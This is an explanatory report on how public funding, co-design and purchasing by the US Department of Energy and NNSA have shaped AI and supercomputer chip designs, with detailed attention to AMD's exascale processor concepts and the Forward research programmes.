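# Government influence over the design of AI chips

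## What is a chip roadmap, and at what points can a government affect it?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies such as NVIDIA and AMD sell for data centres, though Google and, more recently, OpenAI have designed their own. Each of these companies has a roadmap, a plan of which chips it will release, when, and with what features. Public laboratories care about these plans because many of the very large computers they buy for scientific and weapons simulation now use the same families of chips as commercial AI. This field is called high-performance computing (HPC). Governments also want to influence who gets powerful chips and what the chips can do.

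A government can try to influence a roadmap by paying for research, working alongside the vendor's engineers, promising to buy chips, choosing one finished product over another, or making rules. Which of these might work depends a good deal on how far along the chip is.

### What an accelerator contains

AMD's MI455X, a 2026 design, is a typical example. AMD lists eight compute dies (a die is a single piece of silicon), 432 gigabytes of memory stacked close to them, and links to other GPUs. The memory delivers up to 23.3 terabytes a second. The links carry up to 3.6 terabytes a second, which lets 72 of the chips work as one machine. AI chips do their arithmetic in many small repeated units. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU, for example, has 160 "streaming multiprocessors", each with 128 general-purpose cores and four Tensor Cores. Tensor Cores multiply matrices, which is the main operation in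 AI models.

All of these components must share a limited area of silicon. The machines that print chips can expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an introduction to chip-design software. A maker can get round this limit by joining several dies in one package, as AMD does, but every extra die adds cost and draws power. Within a die, using more area for memory leaves less for arithmetic. On Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the main on-chip memory took up almost a third of the die and the matrix unit a quarter, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017).

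Even small features take up die area and power. Google's later TPUs include a unit called the SparseCore, originally meant for the large look-up tables used in advertising and recommendations, which typically takes about 5% of the die and 5% of the power. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, call this relatively inexpensive, which is true for Google because it has found several uses for the unit. A public laboratory that wanted a feature of the same size only for its own use would have to ask the vendor to put it on every chip sold or to design a separate chip.

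### High and low precision

Much of the competition between scientific and AI users for chip area is over precision, the number of digits a chip keeps in each calculation. Computers store fractional numbers much as scientific notation does, with a sign, an exponent that sets the size and a fraction that holds the digits. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits per number, 52 of them for the fraction, and is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Of the two 16-bit formats, FP16 has 10 fraction bits and BF16, which Google devised for AI, has seven. The newest accelerators also work with eight-bit and four-bit numbers.

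FP16's missing digits can make a sum wrong. FP16 can hold every whole number up to 2,048, but just above that it can hold only even ones. If a program adds 1 to 2,048, the true answer, 2,049, is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 2,048. A program that starts at 2,048 and adds 1 a thousand times will therefore end at 2,048 instead of 3,048. In FP64 the same problem starts only at about nine quadrillion. This kind of loss can ruin a physical simulation, which may add millions of small changes to a large quantity.

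AI models tolerate low-precision arithmetic far better, and chip designers keep higher precision for the step that most needs it. TPUs multiply in BF16 but add up the results in 32-bit FP32. Multiplying at lower precision saves a lot of silicon. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, explains that a major part of a multiplier is a square grid of adder circuits, with one more row and column than the format has fraction bits. BF16 therefore needs 8 × 8 = 64 adders, FP16 needs 121 and FP32 needs 576. By the same rule, FP64 needs 53 × 53 = 2,809, about 44 times as many as BF16. Lower precision also increases speed. In NVIDIA's Blackwell, each halving of the number of bits from 16 down to 4 doubles the speed: one multiprocessor does 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock tick in FP16, 8,192 in 8-bit and 16,384 in 4-bit arithmetic (NVIDIA,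 2024).

AMD made this trade in its MI350X and MI355X accelerators. It halved the FP64 speed of the matrix units relative to the previous generation and left the vector units, which handle other arithmetic, unchanged, according to heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*. 8-bit throughput rose by a factor of 1.9 on compute dies of the same 110 square millimetres, according to an AMD engineer's conference talk covered in Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026). The FP64 cut can't explain the whole gain, because AMD also moved to a denser manufacturing process. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes a general shift in which hardware roadmaps now put AI first, even at the expense of traditional HPC.

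### From first idea to volume production

Research comes first, sometimes many years before the chip is used. *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey*, by Loh, Schulte and colleagues, recounts that AMD began work in 2012 on a processor for a supercomputer that the US Department of Energy (DOE) then expected in 2019 or 2020. The machine passed its performance target in 2022. At the research stage, a research group can consider almost any structure for the chip, including some that no factory can yet make.

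OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a useful example of the later steps because its dates are public. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run finished language models. Work started with hiring a team in mid-2024, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026).

A chip project starts with planning. Managers set targets for speed, power, area and cost based on what rivals are likely to be selling, and executives decide whether to fund the project. Architects then draw a floor plan that allots an area to each block of circuitry. A request for a new number format or a security unit is easiest to grant at this point. Blocks can still grow later, and Wong and colleagues mention new instructions and doubled matrix engines as typical late additions, but each addition takes room from a neighbouring block or makes the die bigger.

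In detailed design, engineers write code that specifies what every register and circuit does. Other engineers test the code, and this verification can take 70% of the project's effort. When verification is complete, the team freezes the code. After that, engineers may change what the chip does only to fix a bug, and each fix goes through formal review and new tests. Design software then turns the code into a physical layout of gates and wires.

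Sending that layout to the factory is called tape-out. OpenAI taped out its chip in November 2025, about 16 months after it began hiring and, according to OpenAI (2026), nine months after the initial design. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives a longer usual time of two to three years from concept to tape-out, while Jouppi and colleagues allow two to three years for design, manufacture and deployment together. OpenAI attributes part of its speed to help from its own AI models with the design. If other vendors reach that pace, a ministry on an annual budget will have less time to submit a request before the freeze, but it won't have to guess as far ahead.

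The factory next makes masks, the stencils that print each layer of the chip. One advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars. The first chips come back after roughly two to four months and rarely go on sale. If the engineers find a small fault, they can change only the metal wiring. For a larger one, they must repeat coding, verification and layout, and they usually need a full new set of masks. Synopsys (2025) reports that at least 58% of application-specific chips needed another pass in 2024, though the company sells design software and so has an interest in stressing how difficult chip design is. By late August 2026, OpenAI had spent about three months testing its first sample chips, and a revised version with roughly 25% more performance per watt was already in the factory. The company planned to deploy its first chips by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expected most of the output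 only in late 2027, more than three years after the project began, even though it had moved exceptionally quickly.

Right up to shipping, a vendor can still disable parts of a chip, though it cannot add circuits. Makers already test each chip and permanently disconnect, or "fuse off", parts that do not work, and NVIDIA sells hardly any GPUs with every multiprocessor active. A vendor could use the same method to disable a function on purpose.

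The cost of designing a chip is disputed. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated $725 million for a fairly large chip in a 2-nanometre process, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The same firm's 2018 estimate for 5-nanometre chips was $542 million, and Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* objects that only two or three such chips would exist at that price. In *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, SemiAnalysis rejects similar published figures, citing its work with start-ups that spent a total of $50–75 million, including software, on chips in the older 7-nanometre process. A public funder contributing $50 million would cover at least two-thirds of one of those start-ups' projects, but only 7% of the $725 million one.

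### Where each method fits

| Stage | What can still change | Who decides | Method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Almost everything | Vendor's researchers and their partners | Research contracts, co-design |
| Planning and architecture | Features, number formats, memory, area budgets | Product managers, architects, executives | Co-design, development payments, promises to buy |
| Detailed design, before the freeze | Added instructions, block sizes, at rising cost | Design leads | Development payments for a named feature |
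| Freeze to tape-out | Bug fixes | Change reviewers | Almost none |
| Testing | Wiring, firmware; more with a second full pass | Validation engineers, executives | Feedback from buyers who receive samples |
| Volume production | Software, disabled parts, price | Executives, sales staff | Choice between finished products |

In co-design, the user and the vendor adapt their software and hardware to each other before the vendor fixes the chip's design. This suits the early stages because architects have to guess what users will need. Dean estimated in 2019 that a chip took 18 to 24 months to design, make and install and then had to stay useful for at least three years, so its designers needed to predict demand two to five years ahead. A laboratory that knows what its simulations will require in five years can help them do so. The DOE worked at this early stage through its Forward programmes,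 shared-cost research contracts with chip and computer makers that began in 2012.

Money for a particular product comes later. A buyer can pay part of the non-recurring engineering (NRE), the one-time cost of developing a product, in return for a change to it, or can commit in advance to a purchase. Either offer must come while the vendor can still move chip area between blocks, and must make the change worthwhile for the vendor.

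Choosing between finished chips looks like the weakest method, since the rejected design has already been made. The choice affects later generations, and not always the next one. Synopsys reports that AI chip roadmaps have gone from a release every 18 to 24 months to one every 12. If each chip still takes two or three years to develop, a vendor on that schedule has two or three in progress at once. OpenAI had not yet deployed Jalapeño when it wrote, in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), that the second generation was deep in development and the third was taking shape. A laboratory that tries a new accelerator and finds it inadequate may well be too late to influence its successor and have to try to influence the chip after that.

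A regulation can arrive at any point on the timeline, and its timing affects how the vendor can respond. Architects can design around a rule they know about at the start. Once the chip has taped out, the vendor can comply by disabling part of it, changing the software, paying for a redesign, or not selling the chip where the rule applies.

### What counts as influence

A government has influenced a chip if, without its involvement, the vendor would have built a different chip, built the same one later, or not built it at all. If officials asked for a feature and it then appeared, that alone doesn't establish influence, because the vendor may have been planning the feature anyway.

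AMD's work for the DOE shows how easily a company's own plans can be mistaken for government influence. The department worried in 2011 that commercial priorities might not bring the technology it needed to market in time. AMD's first concept under the research contracts combined a general processor and a GPU in one package, with fast memory stacked close by. But Loh and colleagues say that AMD had already launched a combined processor for consumer computers in 2011, the year before the first contract, and was well on the way to GPUs with stacked memory, which it released in 2015. Both ideas would very probably have gone forward without public money. The money may have changed how soon AMD adapted them to supercomputers, or how much effort it put in, but neither effect is visible in the finished chip.

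Comparing a chip with the vendor's roadmap from before the government stepped in could help show whether the government changed the design, but vendors share those roadmaps only in confidence. The comparison could also mislead, because plans change for other reasons. AMD repeatedly revised its idea of the supercomputer processor over the decade as technology and its own products changed, and there is no way to observe what it would have done without a contract. Participants can describe what they think made the difference, but they have a stake in the answer. Everyone who wrote the AMD retrospective worked for a company that took part in all five Forward programmes, and officials with a budget to defend have reason to claim credit.

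Pressure from public laboratories is a likely explanation for a feature that only they use and that takes up area on every chip the vendor sells. If AI companies also want the feature, its presence shows very little about government influence. Vendor plans dated before the contract help to identify the cause, as does comparison with a rival that had no contract and chose differently. Influence is hardest to establish when a vendor keeps an existing feature. AMD left its FP64 vector units alone when it cut the matrix units, which could reflect pressure from the laboratories, demand from commercial engineering customers, or a wish not to redesign something that worked.

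## How does a public laboratory design a chip together with its maker?

The DOE's main attempt at co-design began at the research stage, when a vendor can still change almost everything. In July 2011 seven of its laboratories asked computer companies what they could build by 2019 or 2020. Over the next decade the department paid for five rounds of joint research, called the Forward programmes.

### The targets of 2011

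The laboratories started with a request for information (RFI), which invites ideas without promising a contract. The official notice, Argonne National Laboratory's *Exascale Research and Development* (2011), describes it as a market survey. Companies had until 2 September to answer in no more than 50 pages, according to insideHPC's *E7 Issues Exacale RFI* (2011), and the DOE needed the answers partly to respond to a request from a House spending subcommittee.

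The RFI described a whole computer and left the chips to the vendors. Loh and colleagues reproduce its main figures. The machine was to have 128 petabytes of memory and reach 1,000 petaflops, or one exaflop, which is 10<sup>18</sup> FP64 calculations a second. Its computing parts were to draw no more than 20 megawatts. The DOE also asked for 300 petaflops on programs less regular than LINPACK, the benchmark that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, so a machine that did well only on LINPACK wouldn't meet the request.

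Vendors had to work out what these totals meant for a single chip. Dividing 20 megawatts by 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second allows 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per calculation, including the energy to move its data. AMD's first concept processor could do 12 trillion calculations a second, so the machine would need at least 83,334 of them. AMD expected to need more than 100,000, because no processor works at full efficiency all the time. With 100,000 processors, each processor and its memory could together draw at most 200 watts.

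Besides worrying about commercial priorities, the DOE also paid for research because, according to The Register (2012), no single vendor could solve every problem alone and vendors were reluctant to share ideas. The timetable shifted more than the performance target. By 2014 the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) was aiming for 2023, but when it announced the last round of contracts in 2017, it hoped for a first machine by 2021. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed one exaflop in 2022.

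### Proposals, contracts and shared costs

The fullest account of the five rounds is the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*. The project, a seven-year, $1.8 billion DOE effort to prepare software and hardware for the new machines, ran the final round. The department's Office of Science and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, shared the public cost.

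After a request for information had shown what vendors might offer, the DOE issued a formal request for proposals. Specialists from the laboratories reviewed the bids and sent recommendations to an executive team, which chose the work and set the funding. For FastForward 2, reviewers came from seven laboratories, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE Extreme-Scale Technology Acceleration*. Each contract set milestones. Laboratory staff called technical representatives helped negotiate the contract, checked progress, and took questions from the vendor's engineers about how scientists would use the machine.

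| Round | Awards | Companies | Public money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | AMD, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA, Whamcloud | $62.5 million | Processors, memory, storage |
| DesignForward | 2013 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | $25.4 million | Networks between processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | $99.2 million | Memory and complete nodes (servers) |
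| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel | $10 million | Whole-system design |
| PathForward | 2017 | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | Over $260 million, plus over $170 million from the companies | Turning designs into products |

The public total is at least $457 million, but sources differ on PathForward's share. The 2017 announcement gave $258 million, according to GovCon Wire's *6 Firms to Receive $258M in DOE Exascale Supercomputer R&D Contracts*. *Exascale Computing Project History and Lessons Learned*, by Kothe (2025), who led the project, gives more than $280 million over four years.

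Even PathForward's funding was small compared with the cost of designing a new chip. If the DOE had divided $260 million equally, each of the six companies would have received about $43 million, or 8% of the 2018 estimate for designing a 5-nanometre chip. The programme's published aims were accordingly modest. The DOE wanted vendors to become confident enough in risky technology to offer it in later bids for the exascale machines, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *PathForward*. Separate NRE contracts, tied to the purchase of particular machines, came afterwards.

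Vendors had to pay at least 40% of the cost of the research, and in return they kept the rights to their inventions. The companies' share was almost exactly 40% according to the published PathForward figures, though Kothe puts it at 40–50%. The requirement also gave companies good reason to propose only what they expected to sell, since they had to add at least two dollars of their own to every three from the government.

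The DOE wanted that commercial interest. Hal Finkel, who was a technical representative for PathForward and later directed a DOE research division, told the Exascale Computing Project that the department invests in technologies that will be "first of a kind but not one of a kind". The department will help pay for the first example of a product but wants other customers to buy it afterwards. This policy rules out some features that only the laboratories need, even if they need them badly.

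According to Loh and colleagues, the department also didn't want to fund work that helped its own scientists only marginally while mostly benefiting markets that had contributed nothing. A suitable project had to be attractive enough for the vendor to sell the result, but not so attractive that the vendor would have done the work on the same schedule without the funding.

### From a scientist's program to a chip design

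The laboratories wrote proxy applications, programs of perhaps a few thousand lines that imitate the demanding parts of a large one, to show chipmakers what their simulation programs needed. Sharing the full programs was impractical because many have millions of lines and some are secret. During design, the chip also exists only as a simulator, a program that imitates the hardware, sometimes one clock tick at a time, and runs far too slowly for a full application. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2017) compared a proxy to a scale model with the wrong weight but useful aerodynamics.

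A simplified flame simulation shows how a proxy can lead to a chip design decision. The program divides space into a grid of cells and calculates each cell's next temperature from the current temperatures of that cell and its six neighbours. If the chip fetches all seven temperatures from main memory as 8-byte FP64 numbers, it reads 56 bytes and writes 8, for a total of 64 bytes per cell. But the program uses each temperature seven times, once for its own cell and once for each neighbour. A chip with enough cache, the small fast memory on the die, can fetch each temperature once and keep it until its last use. This reduces the data moved to 16 bytes per cell, a quarter as much.

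To do this, the cache has to hold about three layers of the grid. If a layer has 512 by 512 cells, three layers of temperatures take up 6.3 megabytes. A flame also contains many chemical substances, and a program that follows 50 quantities in each cell would need about 315 megabytes of cache, which is more than most chips have.

Rewriting the program to work through the grid in columns of 64 by 64 cells can solve this problem, because three layers of all 50 quantities then fit into about 5 megabytes. The chip has to fetch the cells along the edges of each column more than once, but this adds only about 6% to the amount of data it reads.

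With a proxy, an architect can run both versions on a simulator, vary the size of the cache, and see how much speed each extra square millimetre would add. The best answer may be a larger cache, faster memory, or the same chip with a rewritten program. For their own proxies, DOE combustion researchers asked how many registers (the tiny stores that feed the arithmetic units) a chip needed, how far software could reduce memory traffic, and whether to devote chip area to units for special mathematical functions.

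AMD made at least one decision partly in this way. It had planned to help meet the memory target with a second tier of slower, non-volatile memory, but dropped the idea after a study in which DOE programmers chose which data to keep in the fast tier. They often chose badly, because the data their programs used most was already in the cache. AMD was also starting to doubt that the non-volatile memory would be commercially viable in time.

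Proxies were useful partly because they gave engineers and scientists something specific to discuss. Gabriel Loh of AMD told the Exascale Computing Project that proxies helped the company's engineers understand the underlying physics as well as the code. Discussion was necessary because a proxy that leaves out an important part of the original can lead an architect to the wrong design, so Livermore advised that specialists in the science write the proxies or help write them.

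Vendors also had a commercial reason to study the proxies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory pointed out that computing centres use proxies to choose which supercomputer to buy, and the tests for CORAL, a joint DOE purchase, included several. A design that ran the proxies well would have an advantage in such purchases. But a vendor can tune its machine to the proxies and neglect the applications they represent.

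Programmers also needed information from vendors to prepare their code for chips that didn't exist yet. The Exascale Computing Project used abstract machine models, which describe how a computer's parts fit together without giving their number or speed. A "proxy architecture" adds figures for capacity, bandwidth and delay. The project intended the abstract models to be free of non-disclosure agreements so programmers could discuss them openly.

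Laboratory staff and vendors' engineers did much of their joint work at regular meetings and at hackathons, where they worked on code together. Simon Steely of Intel described events at which government scientists ran their programs on Intel's simulators and got preliminary results. AMD's tools ranged from spreadsheets to simulators that tracked each clock tick. Its researchers found that a rough answer right away was often more useful than an exact one several months later, when the assumptions might have changed.

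Kothe recalls, though, that the project had difficulty getting hardware specifications from vendors in time to write debugging tools. The vendors met all 267 PathForward milestones, but Kothe thinks that more freedom to change them would have produced more value, perhaps by allowing more work on new kinds of memory and optical links. The perfect record may mean that the vendors worked well, or that they had agreed to targets they were confident of meeting.

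### What the programmes produced outside AMD

The clearest result outside AMD is Slingshot, the network that connects the processors in the DOE's first three exascale machines, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. Cray, a supercomputer maker that merged into HPE in 2019, worked on open network protocol standards in the first DesignForward round, according to Berkeley Lab. The two DesignForward rounds helped Cray develop Slingshot's architecture. PathForward then helped pay for the Rosetta switch chip and the Cassini card, which connects a server to the network. Slingshot is compatible with Ethernet, the standard used in ordinary data centres, which fits the DOE's aim of supporting products that other customers would also buy.

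The dates and the finished hardware make this better evidence than a general statement of thanks. But Cray built supercomputers and would have needed a new network even without the DOE. The public money more plausibly affected when Slingshot was ready and how well it suited very large machines.

Intel's main result was a storage system called DAOS, which spreads data across many fast solid-state devices. The two FastForward rounds supported the groundwork, and PathForward helped pay for several core features, including support for a common type of solid-state drive. Aurora, at Argonne, uses DAOS. Olivier Franza, an Intel chief architect, said that DAOS led the production rankings of IO500, a list of the fastest storage systems, and had gained momentum through the Forward programmes. DAOS shows that the laboratories influenced Intel's storage plans, but because it is largely software, it provides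 very little evidence about the design of Intel's processors.

The evidence for NVIDIA is a statement by Matthew Bolitho, its director of architecture, that PathForward gave the company "a mandate to do work now on technologies that we were thinking about" for the future. Bringing a chip forward counts as influence, but Bolitho named no technology and gave no dates, so we can't tell which NVIDIA chip changed or by how much. Scott Pakin, a technical representative from Los Alamos National Laboratory, said more generally that larger vendors explored ideas earlier than planned, while some smaller ones tried ideas they might otherwise never have taken up.

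Other work did not reach the first exascale machines. HPE planned to use its PathForward money for optical links and a network based on a standard called Gen-Z, according to CDRinfo, but all three machines use a different network, Slingshot. IBM received money in every round and NVIDIA in four of the five, but neither company's processors are in those machines. The Exascale Computing Project argues that the research still made several of the bids more competitive. That is plausible, and a buyer gains from more strong bids, but outsiders can't check the claim because the bids are confidential.

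Nearly all of these judgements come from people who ran the programmes or worked for companies that received the money. Their numbers also need checking. The Exascale Computing Project credits Frontier with 14.5 megawatts per exaflop, but AMD's researchers report that it drew 21.1 megawatts while running LINPACK at 1.1 exaflops, or 19.2 megawatts per exaflop. Both figures meet the 20-megawatt target, the first by more than a quarter and the second only narrowly. Kothe is also a participant, though his account carries more weight where he criticises his own project.

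One of those criticisms is that the project invested too little in AI. Kothe estimates that AI received less than 5% of the investment and calls this a missed opportunity. CDRinfo reported that IBM, Intel and NVIDIA, describing their PathForward plans in 2017, all said machine learning would play a key role. The laboratories were funding the six vendors to take scientific simulation into account, while these three were also using the programme to prepare for a different and much larger market.

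### New Frontiers

PathForward ended in 2021, and no programme of similar size followed, which Kothe regards as another missed opportunity. The laboratories collected ideas through a new request for information in August 2022, and in September 2024 Oak Ridge invited proposals for New Frontiers, a research programme for supercomputers of 2029 and beyond. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility valued New Frontiers at $23 million, which is less than a tenth of PathForward's public funding and about what one set of masks for an advanced chip can cost.

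Oak Ridge National Laboratory's call, *New Frontiers Technical Requirements* (2024), focuses mainly on energy efficiency but also covers AI accelerators, stacked memory and processors, packages that combine chips from different vendors, faster networks, and software. AMD's exascale research already included two of its topics, computing inside memory and optical links, in 2012, but neither was ready for the first exascale machines.

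Each contract lasts two years, but the products may take five to ten years. The vendor would have to fund at least three more years of work itself, or the DOE would have to pay again. Christopher Zimmer, who directs New Frontiers, told the Exascale Computing Project that Oak Ridge planned a series of calls through 2030. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations* (2024), a large company that pays 40% of the cost can keep its patent rights, as in the earlier rounds.

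Oak Ridge also set conditions to address the old problem of choosing the right projects. It would not fund engineering for anything already on the bidder's roadmap, and the technology needed a potential market beyond the DOE's supercomputers. The roadmap condition is hard to enforce because only the bidder knows all of its plans. The easiest proposal to write would be for work that the bidder already wants to do but has not yet scheduled, which is close to what Bolitho said NVIDIA did under PathForward.

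Proposals for New Frontiers were due on 21 October 2024, according to insideHPC's *‘New Frontiers’* (2024). Oak Ridge's news page for the programme lists only Bethea's (2024) announcement of the call and names no winners. New Frontiers therefore has no public results to compare with Slingshot or DAOS.

Planning five to ten years ahead has also become harder. AI software now moves years ahead of hardware design, according to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a plan for AI hardware research by specialists from universities and companies including NVIDIA, AMD and Google. A physics laboratory often runs the same simulation codes for decades, so it can describe its needs fairly well, but it can't tell the vendor what the much larger AI market will want.

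### Sandia and Los Alamos in 2026

The laboratories also work with vendors outside these research programmes. Sandia National Laboratories, which runs weapons simulations, began urging Intel, AMD and NVIDIA to work on liquid cooling more than a decade ago, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. Liquid cooling, then unusual, has since become common. Sandia may well have made the vendors start earlier, but AI chips now run so hot that the companies would very probably have needed liquid cooling anyway.

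Sandia is still working with NVIDIA on new memory technology, though neither has disclosed the design or said which product might use it. Sandia is also testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, in case the large vendors stop making what the laboratory needs. The chips passed general supercomputing tests in 2026, and Sandia planned to decide in the autumn whether to try them on problems closer to its weapons work. Trying another supplier gives Sandia some protection even if NVIDIA and AMD never change a design for it.

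In July 2026, NNSA announced two supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). HPE will build them around NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which combines Vera CPUs with Rubin GPUs. NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said the agency was co-designing the systems with the two companies "from the ground up".

That may be accurate for the systems, but whether it is accurate for the chips depends on what happened years earlier. The first server with a Vera processor was due at Los Alamos in summer 2026, so NVIDIA had already made the chip. Sandia National Laboratories (2013) estimated that a laboratory has to look more than five years ahead to influence hardware. To influence the chips in a machine that arrives in 2027, a laboratory would have had to start by about 2022.

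Los Alamos may have started working with NVIDIA early enough to influence the design of the Vera processor. NNSA describes a long collaboration between the two on general-purpose processors, and Galen Shipman, who designs advanced systems at the laboratory, said that attention to unmet needs such as high memory bandwidth had greatly improved performance on its hardest programs. NVIDIA may have raised Vera's memory bandwidth partly for Los Alamos. But NNSA also expects Vera to run AI agents, whose developers want fast memory too, and it names no feature that NVIDIA added or changed at the laboratory's request.

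By summer 2026 the laboratory's remaining choices mostly did not involve the chip's circuits. It could still report faults, ask for changes to firmware and compilers, and adapt its own programs to the processor. It may also have had some say with HPE over the number of servers, the balance between general processors and GPUs, the storage and the cooling, where the contracts allowed. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of lower-precision methods in science, argues that co-design must begin early but that its success often depends on software. Los Alamos could still do a lot to improve the software before Mission and Vision go into service. If its tests reveal a problem that needs new circuits, NVIDIA will probably have to fix it in a later processor.

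## What did public research funding change in AMD's chips?

AMD's work under the Forward programmes is unusually well documented. Loh and colleagues follow the company's design up to Frontier. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) extends the account to El Capitan, NNSA's exascale machine at Lawrence Livermore. The two papers describe four versions of one processor concept and explain why AMD kept changing it.

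When the research began in 2012, AMD was backing out of the market for data-centre CPUs (general-purpose processors) and had no convincing data-centre GPU, according to The Next Platform's *AMD's Long And Winding Road To The Hybrid CPU-GPU Instinct MI300A* (2024). Two years later it won $32 million from the second FastForward round, about a third of that round's money.

### The 2012 concept

AMD's concept, the Exascale Heterogeneous Processor (EHP), was an accelerated processing unit (APU), AMD's name for a CPU and a GPU in one package with shared memory. Eight CPU cores would run the operating system and the parts of a program that must run step by step. The GPU would do up to 12 teraflops, or 12 trillion FP64 calculations a second. Eight stacks of memory beside them would together hold 128 gigabytes and deliver about 4 terabytes a second, or 512 gigabytes a second per stack. Outside the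 package, AMD planned modules of non-volatile memory, which is slower but keeps its contents without power. Each module would have a small processor under its memory dies, an arrangement called processing in memory. Optical links would connect the package to these modules and to the rest of the machine.

Shared memory reduces both programming work and running time. With a separate GPU, a program typically reserves memory twice, copies its data to the GPU, waits for the calculation and copies the results back. The copies usually travel over a link that carries tens of gigabytes a second. In an APU, the CPU writes the data once and the GPU reads it from the same place, at the full speed of the stacked memory.

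AMD expected to need more than 100,000 of these processors, each drawing at most 200 watts, to reach one exaflop. The DOE wanted 128 petabytes of memory, or about 1.28 terabytes per processor. The eight memory stacks could hold only a tenth of that, so the design also included non-volatile memory.

AMD proposed fitting everything into one package by stacking the CPU die on top of three GPU dies of about 4 teraflops each. In 2012, AMD had no plans for products with stacked processor dies, but it expected the technique to be available by 2019 or 2020.

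### Three revisions

By 2014 AMD expected the cost of advanced silicon to rise steeply. The Next Platform puts the increase at 2.5 times per unit of area between the 14/16-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations. AMD responded across the company by building processors from chiplets, small dies that it could use in several products. The second version of the EHP used the CPU chiplets from AMD's ordinary servers and the I/O die that connects them to memory and other devices.

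These parts lay side by side and took up room the memory needed, so AMD moved the memory on top of the GPU, in four stacks of 16 layers. It also removed the non-volatile memory, along with the optical links to it, after DOE programmers had difficulty using that memory and AMD doubted its commercial prospects. But 16-layer stacks were not available in time, and memory on top of the GPU would have trapped its heat.

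The third version, from about 2016, went back to eight stacks of eight layers and doubled the number of GPU chiplets. AMD kept the memory on top of the GPU and put an "active interposer" underneath, a large die with wiring and supporting circuits. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2017) attributes the use of chiplets here to lower cost and reuse in other markets.

This version was too hard to manufacture. Each interposer would have covered more than 400 square millimetres and carried four GPU chiplets, each with its own memory stack on top. AMD's stacked commercial processors had only one cache chiplet, of a few tens of square millimetres, on top of a CPU. Smith and colleagues conclude that the assembly process could not have matured in time for Frontier and that the design would have produced more heat than cooling systems of the time could remove.

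AMD had been trying to fit the design into its standard server package. In the fourth version, from about 2018, AMD allowed a larger package and laid two big GPU dies and two CPU chiplets flat inside it. The server I/O die still fitted badly because it forced the two GPU dies far apart, its links were too slow for stacked memory, and several of its connections would have gone unused. The package also fixed the ratio of CPU to GPU, which might not suit every customer.

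Only the removal of non-volatile memory has a documented link to the laboratories' scientists. Cost, heat, manufacturing and the reuse of commercial parts account for most of the other changes. Customers encouraged that reuse. AMD's researchers wrote, in an article quoted in HPCwire's *AMD's Exascale Strategy Hinges on Heterogeneity* (2015), that supercomputer buyers strongly preferred not to pay for components made only for them. Their article still included non-volatile memory about a year after the EHP had dropped it, so AMD's public descriptions are a poor guide to its plans at any particular date.

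### The processors in Frontier

AMD had also studied a design with separate CPU and GPU packages. System builders liked it because they could choose the ratio of CPUs to GPUs, or pair AMD's GPUs with another company's CPUs. Frontier used a mixture of this design and the EHP.

Each Frontier node has one 64-core CPU and four MI250X accelerators, each with two GPU dies and eight memory stacks. One MI250X and two of the CPU's eight chiplets together have the same set of parts as one fourth-version EHP, so Loh and colleagues describe the node as four EHPs joined by a shared I/O die. Any processor can address all the memory in the node, and the hardware keeps the processors' cached copies of the data consistent.

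But Frontier's CPUs and GPUs still have separate memory, so the machine has the programming convenience of an APU without most of the speed. A GPU die can exchange 36 gigabytes a second in each direction with the CPU, compared with about 1,600 with its own memory. *Frontier* (2023), Oak Ridge's paper on the machine, predicts that most users will keep their data in GPU memory and avoid moving it.

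The CPU is the part most clearly made for Oak Ridge. It has the same cores as a commercial AMD server processor, but its custom I/O die uses AMD's own fast links in place of the standard PCIe connections. The MI250X differs from the ordinary MI250 mainly in using those links. AMD's research had explored this kind of connection, but Oak Ridge's purchase of a machine may explain the custom die better than the research funding does. Oak Ridge issued its request for proposals in April 2018 and placed the order that November, according to Rogers in *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?*.

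| | 2012 concept | Frontier, per MI250X | El Capitan, per MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Peak FP64 speed | 12 teraflops | 47.9 teraflops | about 63 teraflops |
| Stacked memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |
| Number in the machine | over 100,000 | 37,632 | about 45,000 |
| Share of the machine's power | up to 200 W | about 560 W | about 660 W |

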